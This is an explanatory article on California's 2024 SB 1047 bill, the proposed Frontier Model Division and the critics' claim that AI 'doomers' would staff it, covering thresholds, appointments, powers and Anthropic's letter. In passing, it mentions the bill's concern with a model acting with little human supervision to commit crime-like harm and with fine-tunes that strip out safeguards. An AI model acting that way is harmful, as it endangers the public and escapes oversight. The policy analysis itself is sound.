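# The warning that SB 1047's Frontier Model Division would be run by AI "doomers"

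## What SB 1047 proposed and where the Frontier Model Division fitted in

In 2024 the California Legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the companies building the largest AI models and set up a small state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them. Some opponents warned that the office would be run by AI "doomers", people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction. Legislators took the division out of the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September.

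Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Three outside groups formally backed the bill as sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI); Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy group worried that three companies control most cloud computing; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Industry associations and many startups opposed it. The most important opponents here are Andreessen Horowitz (usually called a16z), a large venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, and Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and coaches very young startups.

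Much of the formal opposition was about the bill's rules and the risks it was meant to address, whereas the warning about doomers was about the people who would work at the division. In the legislative analyses that CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) collects, the California Chamber of Commerce complains of vague requirements, harsh penalties and liability for harm that other people do with a model. The trade group Chamber of Progress calls the feared scenarios "speculative fiction".

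"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well end in human extinction. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Some of its members and donors fund work on catastrophic AI risk, but many others work on malaria or factory farming, so the two labels don't describe the same people. Regulatory capture happens when an interest group, usually the regulated industry, gains control of a public regulator. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, used the phrase in that usual sense about another part of SB 1047, because it feared that donations to a planned public computing cluster would give large technology companies influence over the project. The warning about the division was also about capture, but by supporters of a cause instead of an industry.

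### What the bill asked of developers

The duties changed several times. This section describes the 3 July 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) because it was the last version to contain the division.

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. It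 also noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25.

The bill tried to prevent "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it, plus other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that anyone could already find elsewhere.

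Before training began, the developer had to set up cybersecurity protections, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The protocol also had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and set out the conditions for a full shutdown. The shutdown duty had alarmed open-source developers, who feared having to build a kill switch into models that anyone can download. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June amendments dealt with this by limiting the duty to models under the developer's control.

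The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause critical harm and to add reasonable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited release. No state official had to approve a model first. Within 30 days of release and every year after that, the developer had to send the state a certification of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model). From 2028, the bill also required it to hire an independent auditor every year.

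The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. It would have barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers to the state. To give researchers and startups access to computing power, it proposed CalCompute, the public computing cluster that had worried the Future of Life Institute.

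Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue violators in civil court, and the Labor Commissioner would handle some whistleblower cases. Penalties could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. A court could order a shutdown or deletion only if the model had already caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The division could advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but the bill gave it no right to sue.

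Some early criticism makes sense only in light of the spring versions of the bill, which worked differently. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March text required a developer to decide first whether it could reasonably rule out that a model would have a "hazardous capability". If it could, it certified this to the division under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most other duties. The developer had to decide before training, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly privacy committee largely agreed that the mechanism was confusing. The committee's June amendments removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks.

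### The division as an institution

The division would have received most of this paperwork. Its staff would have read the yearly certifications, published summaries of them and of incident reports, and issued guidance. From 2027, they would also have updated the computing thresholds.

Until June 2024 the bill placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own information technology projects under the state's chief information officer. The Assembly privacy committee then gave the division two new jobs, accrediting auditors and adjusting the thresholds. The committee acknowledged in its analysis that these jobs would let the division determine which companies the law covered and how strictly the state would apply it. To add supervision, the committee moved the division up to the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology's parent,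 and put a new Board of Frontier Models directly above it, with five members chosen by the Governor and the Legislature. The committee hoped that bringing various perspectives onto the board would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias".

Developers would have paid for the division through fees, including one for filing a certification. The fees could not have exceeded the reasonable cost of running the division, and they would have gone into a dedicated fund that it could spend only after the Legislature appropriated the money. Only fees would have gone into the fund, so the division would not have received money from penalties when it helped find that a company had broken the law.

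The size of the office is less clear. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of 5 August 2024, which CalMatters reproduces, includes the Government Operations Agency's estimate that the division and the board together would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The analysis assigns this cost to the state's General Fund and gives no estimate of fee income or number of posts.

A reasonable guess is that the Frontier Model Division would have had between eight and forty staff. In May, when the division still belonged to the Department of Technology, the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis reported that the department expected to need 26 people, 24 of them permanent, at a cost of over $7 million to start and over $9 million a year after that. Those figures also covered CalCompute. By August the department wanted 16 continuing posts for CalCompute alone, and subtracting them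 from the 24 permanent posts would leave eight for the division. That number is shaky, because both the division's tasks and its parent agency had changed in between. An estimate based on money is higher. The department budgeted $3.7 million for its 16 CalCompute posts, or about $230,000 each, and at that rate a division budget of $5 million to $10 million would pay for about 22 to 43 people if all of it went on salaries. Some of it would probably have gone on outside consultants, whom the department planned to use because private employers often pay two or three times as much for people with generative AI skills. According to the Assembly analysis, the Government Operations Agency could expect the same difficulty.

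### Which version existed when

Wiener made the idea public in September 2023 by releasing an outline numbered SB 294. The later dates below come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a legislative tracking page. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an early printing of the bill, already places the division in the Department of Technology, with its own fund for fees. The 5 June text on LegiPlex, another tracking site, still places it there.

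| Date | What happened | State of the office |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener releases an outline, a statement of intent to legislate | No operative text, so no office yet |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | Division in the Department of Technology, no board |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee hears the bill | Same |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee amends and passes it | Same place, fewer tasks |
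| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32–1 | Same |
| 18–20 June | Assembly privacy committee passes it with amendments | Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board |
| 3 July | Assembly amends it again | Same structure; last text with the division |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments | No division; the board stays |
| 28–29 August | Assembly passes it, 48–16; Senate agrees, 30–9 | No division; a nine-member board |
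| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | Nothing becomes law |

An objection made in April or May was about a division inside an executive department with no board over it. From 20 June, the same objection holds only if it also applies to a division overseen by a board, with a seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. After 15 August the bill no longer included the division, so a warning from the last weeks of the debate holds only if it applies to the enlarged board or the Government Operations Agency.

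Official summaries of the bill do not always reflect the version current at the time. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for its 2 July hearing places the division in the Department of Technology in its synopsis, but in the Government Operations Agency in its list of provisions. The Appropriations analysis in August still lists accrediting auditors among the division's tasks, although the California Legislature had replaced that task on 3 July with guidance on how to conduct an audit.

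## The claim that AI safety advocates would fill the posts

### Who made the claim

The earliest traceable version of the claim comes from Brian Chau, who wrote in the newsletter From the New World some time after the Senate vote of 21 May 2024. He said the bill would "cede control to a regulatory agency of unelected decels". "Decel" is short for decelerationist, an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down. Beside his article *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, Reason magazine identified Chau as executive director of the Alliance for the Future. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the Alliance among the bill's opponents.

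Chau did not explain how such people would get the jobs. He called the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, "an extremist organization" and warned that California risked "becoming captured to an extreme ideology". He described the division as part of the Department of Technology, so he was attacking the version of the bill that had no board.

Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center (a think tank affiliated with George Mason University), came closer to explaining how safety advocates could end up in the posts. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the website Pirate Wires, he wrote that people who draft and advise on a law are often well placed for "a bureaucratic or other gatekeeping role" in enforcing it. He also summarized most of the movement's policy proposals as a request to "put us in charge of AI development and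 AI chips".

Ball's article, the best statement of the argument, is undated but almost certainly came out after the Frontier Model Division had been removed from the bill. He lists Nancy Pelosi among the bill's opponents and treats the Assembly vote of 28 August as still to come. Pelosi announced her opposition on 16 August, the day after the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the amendments that removed the division. Ball never mentions the division by name, and his wording is loose enough to cover the nine-member board that stayed in the bill, so his argument isn't really about the division.

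There is no traceable statement by the venture investors Martin Casado, Anjney Midha or Garry Tan that doomers would run the division. Casado and Midha are general partners at a16z, and Tan is the head of Y Combinator. Casado fought the bill hard, and Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, called him "a particularly forceful voice" among the investors who opposed it. His opposition to the bill is not evidence of what he thought of the division's future staff.

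Midha's objections are easier to check because a16z published them on 19 June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha called the safety concerns behind the bill "largely science fiction and theoretical" and complained that legislators had focused on "entirely non-existent concerns". He was complaining that doomers had already persuaded the legislators. When he talked about regulatory capture, he meant capture by large technology companies, whose lawyers and lobbyists could shape the bill's definitions to suit the companies. The published interview was edited from a podcast conversation, so Midha may have said more on the recording. Any of the three may also have made the claim on X, but nobody should attribute it to them without a quotation.

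Other critics of the division mostly had different worries. Freedom with AI, an opposition group quoted by Chamber of Progress, saw the bill as a bid for "regulatory capture by the big corps". According to Brookings, the most hyperbolic critics said the division would have "police powers" to jail developers. Ball himself raised a different objection in a May debate about the bill on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, arguing that AI companies would pay their regulators' salaries, which could lead to capture by industry. A commenter on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, similarly suggested that technology lobbyists could make sure the division did "jack diddly".

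### The argument behind it

Ball's remark turns into a prediction about the division only with some extra assumptions. The full argument would go roughly like this:

1. AI safety advocates shaped the bill.
2. Few other people have both the expertise to staff an office like this and the wish to work there.
3. Therefore safety advocates would get most of the jobs, or at least the important ones.

There is good evidence for the first step, and the second is partly right. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two steps alone, because it also depends on who makes the appointments.

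### How far the sponsors shaped the bill

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, described the group's role in the bill on The Cognitive Revolution in May. Wiener had published his outline in 2023 and then asked the Action Fund and the other sponsors to help turn it into a bill. Calvin said Wiener sought help after he "got freaked out about AI risk", and denied that AI companies had secretly written the bill. He said the sponsors gave technical advice, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions.

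Critics thought this understated the sponsors' role. Brandon Gorrell wrote in Pirate Wires in July 2024 that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name", a phrase Ball later used too. Gorrell first reported that the Center for AI Safety had set up the Action Fund after Wiener contacted the center about AI regulation. After Calvin contacted him, Gorrell added that Wiener had then approached the new Action Fund about becoming a sponsor.

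The two accounts are closer than they sound. In both, Wiener made the approach and the Action Fund supplied expertise, and 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Calvin about the bill, introduced him as someone who had "helped shape" it. Safety advocates seem to have had a large influence on the original design, but less on the parts that matter most for staffing. The 3 July text lists eight rounds of amendments, and the Assembly privacy committee put a board above the division. The other two sponsors also had their own priorities, so "the sponsors" and "the doomers" aren't the same group.

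Critics also cited grants from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker closely associated with effective altruism. Gorrell reported that it had given the Center for AI Safety around $10 million. Ball added that it had given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, Wiener's best-known cause. Of this, $500,000 had gone to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills in 2021. Ball reads these grants as evidence of long-standing influence over Wiener. They do show that Wiener and the funder had been on the same side before, but they are weak evidence about his motives, since he had been working on housing since at least 2018 and plenty of people support both more housing and AI safety. They also don't show whom a state agency would have hired in 2025.

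### The Gray Swan affair

The most concrete accusation of self-interest was about Gray Swan, a startup that sells AI safety and security tools. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded it. The company launched publicly in mid-July 2024, about two weeks after he testified for SB 1047 before the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a compliance market that his own organization had helped to create. At first he also reported that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division designate the outside auditors whom developers had to hire. That power would have connected the division's staff directly to a market in which Gray Swan might compete. Pirate Wires later corrected the claim. The mistake is understandable, since the division had lost the task of accrediting auditors only on 3 July.

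Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would be like an accounting firm's, checking whether a company had done what it said it would do. He said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer them and that he was not involved in any such work. Gorrell, unconvinced, pointed out that an auditor would need test data, which a product like Gray Swan's Shade could collect, and that developers might buy the company's services for their safety protocols even if it never audited anyone. I think his point about the market is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on who worked at the division.

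On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) published a statement denying that it was or would become a compliance auditor. It said it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks gave up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

His divestment removed the direct financial interest, but it doesn't show whether there had been a real conflict before. The story concerned a private company's possible customers. Neither Gorrell nor Ball reported that Hendrycks, Calvin or anyone else at the two organizations wanted a job at the division, or that Wiener had offered one.

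### Who else could have done the work

Ball said the advocates had early influence because they were "the only ones who showed up" when legislators began asking about AI after ChatGPT's release. If that had still been true in 2025, they would also have had a big advantage in hiring.

But Ball's own article suggests that this was no longer true, and that many experts weren't doomers. He describes the US Senate's AI forums, which started in fall 2023 and brought in more than 150 leaders from universities, startups, investment firms and large technology companies, along with people from outside the field. He also says hundreds of academic researchers had called SB 1047 unworkable.

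The argument has some force because those experts might not have applied. People who think an agency shouldn't exist rarely want to work for it. The gap between state and private pay would have discouraged them further, while someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has an unusually strong reason to accept a lower salary. Even Calvin worried about the "existing technical expertise or lack thereof within governments" and doubted that a state could compete with the AI companies.

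So safety advocates would probably have been overrepresented among the technical applicants, but that doesn't mean they would have filled the office. Much of the division's work would have been administrative or legal, such as processing certifications, setting fees and drafting model jury instructions, and wouldn't have required a specialist in AI alignment. A state job could also have attracted academics on leave, security specialists, or young people hoping to move to an AI company afterwards.

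A comparable federal appointment came in April 2024, when the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and had publicly given double-digit odds of an AI takeover. In March, VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some of the agency's staff threatened to resign over his expected appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity.

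This shows that a government looking for AI safety expertise may well give a senior post to someone whom critics call a doomer. It would have been an obvious example for opponents of SB 1047, but neither Chau nor Ball used it in the articles described here. Ball did attack the institute's misuse guidelines as impossible for open-source developers to follow, but he did not mention Christiano. The example is also limited, because Christiano worked under a director, Elizabeth Kelly, who came from economic policy at the White House, and the institute had no enforcement power.

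### Who would have made the appointments

The California Legislature's 3 July text left the top appointments to elected officials:

| Position | Who would choose | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive officer of the board | Governor | Senate confirmation; the Governor could dismiss the officer at any time |
| Board member | Governor | From the open-source community; Senate confirmation |
| Board member | Governor | From the AI industry; Senate confirmation |
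| Board member | Governor | From academia; Senate confirmation |
| Board member | Speaker of the Assembly | None |
| Board member | Senate Rules Committee | None |
| The division's two advisory committees | The division | No reserved seats |

It is hard to see how safety advocates could have taken control of the board without the Governor's cooperation. Even if the Speaker and the Rules Committee had both picked committed safety advocates, the Governor's three appointees could have outvoted them. The board seats were to start on 1 January 2026, a year before the end of Newsom's term, so the governor who vetoed the bill would have made the first three of these appointments.

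The reserved seats are a weaker protection than they look because they specify a member's background, not their views. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent academics in AI, endorsed SB 1047, while fellow academics Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The industry member could have come from a startup that opposed the bill or from a large AI company whose leaders worry about extinction. The open-source seat would probably have done the most to keep a critic on the board, because many open-source developers feared the bill.

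If Newsom had signed the bill, it would normally have taken effect in January 2025, a year before the board needed to have any members. An executive officer could have been in charge alone during that year, when the division might have hired its first staff. Early hires can matter a lot in an office this small. However, the Governor would have chosen that officer too.

Appointments to the advisory committees faced fewer checks. One committee would have advised the Governor on when AI might justify proclaiming a state of emergency, and the division could have appointed that committee's members without Senate confirmation. This looks like the easiest way for safety advocates to have gotten official roles, but they would have been advisers with no authority over developers.

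The provisions creating the division set no qualifications for its ordinary staff and don't say who would hire them, so the state's usual rules would have applied. California's constitution requires that permanent civil-service appointments be based on merit, as determined by competitive examination. This makes it difficult for a bill's sponsor to give posts to its friends. Advocates could still have won jobs fairly, and if applicants were asked for experience in testing models for catastrophic risks, people from safety organizations would have had an advantage. Employees who thought the division was breaking the law could have reported it to the State Auditor.

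Chau was writing in May about the version of the bill without a board, where civil-service rules would have been the main protection, so his worry was more reasonable then than it would have been in July.

### What Wiener answered

Wiener replied to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z regarding Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He addressed their letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. By then a16z had also argued in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment (Fortune, 2024).

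Most of the letter is about how the bill would affect developers. Wiener denied that they could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. He rejected the claim that startups would face new liability and argued that companies couldn't escape the law by leaving California, because it covered anyone doing business in the state. He also defended the definition of an AI model and the computing threshold, and asked both firms for detailed amendments, which he said he had not yet received.

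His rebuttals do not cover the division's staffing. He comes closest when he answers the charge that the bill would effectively ban open-source AI. He notes that recent amendments had reserved a board seat for the open-source community and required the division to seek that community's input when making regulations. He adds that the division would take academic researchers and industry into account when changing the computing threshold.

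These points are relevant to the warning about doomers, but Wiener offered them to reassure open-source developers. He said he was correcting "several of the inaccuracies" in the two firms' statements, so he may have seen the staffing claim and left it out. It seems more likely that neither firm had made much of it, because Wiener complains at length in the letter about inflammatory distortions and would probably have answered an accusation that extremists would run a new state agency.

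## How much power the division's staff would have had

The Frontier Model Division's staff could have done only what the law allowed, even if they all expected AI to kill everyone. The California Legislature's 3 July text of the bill gave the division many tasks, but most involved collecting documents or giving advice.

| Power | What the staff would have done | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Collected safety protocols, certifications and incident reports, and published summaries | Developers had to file, and the division chose the format and yearly date of certifications |
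| Obtaining records | Asked operators of large computing clusters for customer records | Yes |
| Charging fees | Set fees to cover the division's reasonable costs | Yes |
| Safety and audit guidance | Recommended standards, tests and auditing practices | Developers had to consider the safety guidance but could depart from it |
| Emergency guidance | Described AI events that might justify a state of emergency, and possible responses | No; the Governor kept full authority |
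| Advising the Attorney General | Pointed out possible violations | No; the Attorney General decided whether to sue |
| Jury instructions | Drafted model instructions for trials under the law | No; the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, could reject them |
| Advising lawmakers | Appointed an open-source committee to advise the Legislature on incentives such as tax credits | No |
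| Compute thresholds | From 2027, issued yearly regulations on how much computing power made a model "covered" | Yes |

Since the division could neither block models nor fine developers, the staff's one major binding power was over the thresholds.

### How much the guidance mattered

The bill would have required developers to consider the guidance, but they could have disagreed with it and done something else without breaking the law. The guidance might still have mattered in court, because the bill required "reasonable assurance" without saying which tests would provide it. A company that had rejected official advice before a disaster would have had to explain why. The model jury instructions also had to cover how to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies, so jurors could have been given the staff's wording if the Judicial Council had adopted it.

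In the spring, the division's guidance had much more legal force. The 5 June text on LegiPlex required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included the division's. Their safety protocols also had to meet any further criteria the division set. The Assembly privacy committee removed both requirements later that month, in the same set of amendments that gave the division power over the thresholds.

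In Labenz's August podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund described the division as issuing "guidance rather than mandatory rules". That is true of the July text but not of the spring versions. When Brian Chau warned in May about an agency of "decels", the bill would have let the agency write safety rules for the largest developers, although the agency could not yet change which models the law covered.

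The division's role in advising lawmakers also shrank. Under the March version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, the division would have given the Legislature technical help with any AI bill on request. That role would have been useful to an advocate, but the bill no longer included it by 5 June.

### Wiener's answer and a16z's objection

Wiener discussed the division's powers in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), a podcast for the legal website Lawfare released on 5 August. The host, Kevin Frazier, suggested that the division would have "arguably the main role in enforcing" the law. Wiener replied that it had "very, very little authority". He said it would receive reports, and its only power would be to adjust the 10^26 threshold after a few years. He said it could not change the $100 million floor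 and that the Attorney General would enforce the law. He added that he was "not wedded" to the division.

Most of Wiener's account matches the July text. He was right about enforcement, except for whistleblower cases, which the Labor Commissioner would handle, and that only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure. He still placed the division in the Department of Technology, although the bill had moved it elsewhere in June. He left out the second threshold, for fine-tuned models, which the division could also change and which had no minimum cost.

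Three days earlier, a16z had sent him a letter that was much more critical of the same power. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on changes to the thresholds and gave the division "far too much unchecked discretion". The firm feared that the division would bring more and more startups under the law. This objection would apply whoever worked there, and a16z did not support it with any claim about doomers.

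The bill required new thresholds to reflect scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of critical harm. The division also had to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the division's discretion "considerably constrained".

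That may be too generous, since a determined official could probably find some scientific support for a wide range of numbers. The rulemaking process might have been a better protection. California agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation, take public comments and send it to the state's Office of Administrative Law for review, and the bill made no exception for the division. If the division issued no regulation, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

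For newly trained models, the $100 million floor made the power much weaker than a16z suggested, because a model had to exceed both the floor and the compute threshold. Suppose that by 2027 the price of computing had fallen to $50 million for 10^26 operations. Any model costing over $100 million would then use more than 2 × 10^26 operations and already exceed the threshold, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would add no models. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt some developers from the law.

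Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported SB 1047, drew the same conclusion about the amended bill in his August *Guide to SB 1047*. He was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, so the state could raise the thresholds but not usefully lower them. If he was wrong and they cost $200 million, halving the threshold would have covered models costing between $100 million and $200 million. That could have affected some startups. a16z pointed out that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million, though a company that raises that much doesn't necessarily spend it on computing for one model.

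### What a lower fine-tuning threshold could have done

Mowshowitz's reassurance depended on a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning that legislators didn't add until August, so a16z was right on this point in July.

Suppose a startup sold a homework tutor built on an open model large enough to be a covered model. Under the July thresholds, the startup would have become the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that is $30 million of computing, far more than a tutoring company would normally spend. If the division had cut the fine-tuning threshold to 10^22 operations in 2027, the startup would have crossed it after spending $10,000 at the same price.

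It would then have had the same duties as a company that had spent $100 million, from the safety protocol to the yearly audit. The fine for a first violation could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used "to train the covered model", but the text is unclear about whether that includes the original training. The maximum fine would be over $10 million if the original training counts and $1,000 if it doesn't.

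The committee that gave the division this power had a serious reason to expect a reduction, even though a threshold this low may sound absurd. Its analysis cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. If a model trained with 10^26 operations had the same proportions, and each token took the same amount of computing in both stages, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would take only about 1.5 × 10^18 operations and cost around $1.50. The calculation doesn't justify a threshold of 10^18, because a change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous, but it does show that someone sincerely worried about catastrophic misuse could have made a respectable case for a number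 far below 3 × 10^25.

A compute threshold can't separate a fine-tune that strips out a model's safeguards from one that makes it better at teaching algebra. Any number low enough to catch the first would also catch many harmless products. The bill required covered models to pose "the greatest risk" of critical harm, so an opponent could have argued that homework tutors didn't qualify. That argument might well have won, but the startup would still have had to contest the threshold.

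The rule also applied only to fine-tuned versions of covered models, and in June 2024 the committee knew of no model large enough to be covered. In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz counts three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but those totals are for training models from scratch, so they are irrelevant to a threshold for fine-tuning. The firm also claims that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under the bill's definition, however, a person who fine-tuned below the threshold was not a developer, and the original developer remained responsible for the modified copy.

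Because of that last rule, doomers might not have wanted the lowest possible threshold. Lowering it would have moved responsibility from a few rich companies to many small ones, and some safety advocates might have preferred to leave responsibility with the companies best able to test a model.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Calvin spoke, said that certain revisions to the bill had seemed to give "too much power" to the "frontier model board", and that a misguided board "could easily have done more harm than good". He had been inclined to withdraw his tentative support. He probably meant the June amendments, although he wrongly thought that legislators had since removed the board. His concession is still significant because he said he would sign the final bill if he were governor.

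### Ball's argument about an idle office

Dean Ball thought the division would cause trouble even if nobody there was a doomer. He explained why in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a Hyperdimensional essay he wrote shortly after the Assembly privacy committee proposed its June amendments. He assumed that over the next 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the income of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups would pressure regulators directly or through politicians.

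In his scenario, the office starts out with very little to do. The FBI and other agencies take over if AI-assisted attacks become common, and otherwise the staff spend their time filing certifications. Because the office is new and the staff want to prove its worth, they start looking for problems.

Meanwhile, parents begin using AI to teach their children at home, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and may have to lay off teachers. The teachers' unions complain to legislators, who want to know whether the AI tutors are biased or follow the state curriculum. The division has no authority over schools, but it is the state's expert on the models behind the tutors, and its budget depends on those legislators. So the staff review the developers' safety paperwork again and decide that the assurances are less reasonable than they first thought. They send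 the developers a stern letter, and a lawsuit may follow. In gratitude, the legislators give the division more staff and wider powers.

Ball used teachers only as an example and invited readers to substitute any other powerful group. He also thought the fine-tuning threshold would make the problem worse, because the division could change it "at will" and perhaps set different levels for different industries. This goes too far, because the July text called for one fine-tuning threshold, based on the risk of critical harm, and a separate threshold for education would have been very hard to defend.

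The beginning of the story is believable. The division might have had no covered models in its first year, so even a staff of eight could have been short of work. The lawsuit is less likely, because the division would have had to convince the Attorney General to sue, and bad teaching isn't a critical harm. But the July text allowed civil penalties for violations that had hurt nobody, so an Attorney General who wanted to pressure a company could have used a flaw in its safety protocol.

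Wider powers would have required a new law, which the Legislature could have passed whether or not the division existed. One reader of Hyperdimensional argued for the bill on the grounds that, after a scandal, politicians without an agency to call on would panic and write a worse law. Mowshowitz likewise warned that "a crisis does not typically make good law". Ball called the reader's concern reasonable but thought there were much cheaper ways to prepare than a permanent agency. His main objection was to "creating people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day". If the risks never appeared, the state would be paying "two dozen" such people for nothing.

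He preferred to leave narrow interventions to the Attorney General, who has plenty of other work. That would solve the idleness problem but not the political pressure, which the Attorney General could face even without a division. A reader of *Guide to SB 1047* on the forum LessWrong imagined Newsom seeing a misleading AI-generated image and phoning the Attorney General to demand that the state shut down Grok, the chatbot that made it.

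### Whether the predictions of capture fit together

By August, critics had predicted that safety advocates, AI companies or groups like the teachers' unions would control the division. Ball suggested all three at different times. He told a reader that capture by industry, which Midha also feared, "seems quite likely", and repeated his point about the companies' fees. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he predicted that the division would be "inexpertly staffed" and exposed to political pressure, a description that sounds more like ordinary bureaucrats than AI safety specialists.

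These groups couldn't all have gotten what they wanted from the same decision. A committed doomer would probably have seen a dispute over homework tutors as a distraction and would have been hard for an AI company to win over, so a staff of committed doomers would have been some protection against the other kinds of capture. The predictions are easier to reconcile if they describe different periods. Safety advocates might have taken many of the first jobs, when few other people cared about the work. Companies and unions would have had more reason to get involved later, as AI began to affect more industries and the first staff moved on.

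Wiener told Frazier that he expected no regulatory capture, and noted that Google and Meta opposed the bill. That is a good reply to the charge that they were behind it, but a company that opposes a law can still try to influence the regulator after it passes. At least one reader who supported the bill was more pessimistic, telling Ball that they had "already expected regulatory capture" and thought slower innovation was acceptable in exchange for protection against catastrophe.

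Different groups could also have wanted the same decision for different reasons. A safety advocate might have pushed for a low fine-tuning threshold because a little retraining can remove a model's safeguards. Meta, which releases large open models, would have gained from a low threshold because other companies would have been responsible for more of the modified versions of its models.

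## How the division was removed in August 2024 and what replaced it

A request from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, probably did the most to end the division. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 but would if legislators made a long list of changes, including eliminating the Frontier Model Division.

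Anthropic mainly objected to the state stepping in before any harm had occurred. Under the July text, the Attorney General could sue a company over an inadequate safety protocol even if nobody had been hurt, so someone had to decide in advance what an adequate protocol looked like. Anthropic thought it was too early for that. It had spent months writing its own safety policy, with its chief executive taking part, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It warned that state agencies with no experience of building frontier models might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe. Anthropic wanted companies to choose their own protocols and to share liability if a catastrophe exposed a bad one, which would have left the division with little to do.

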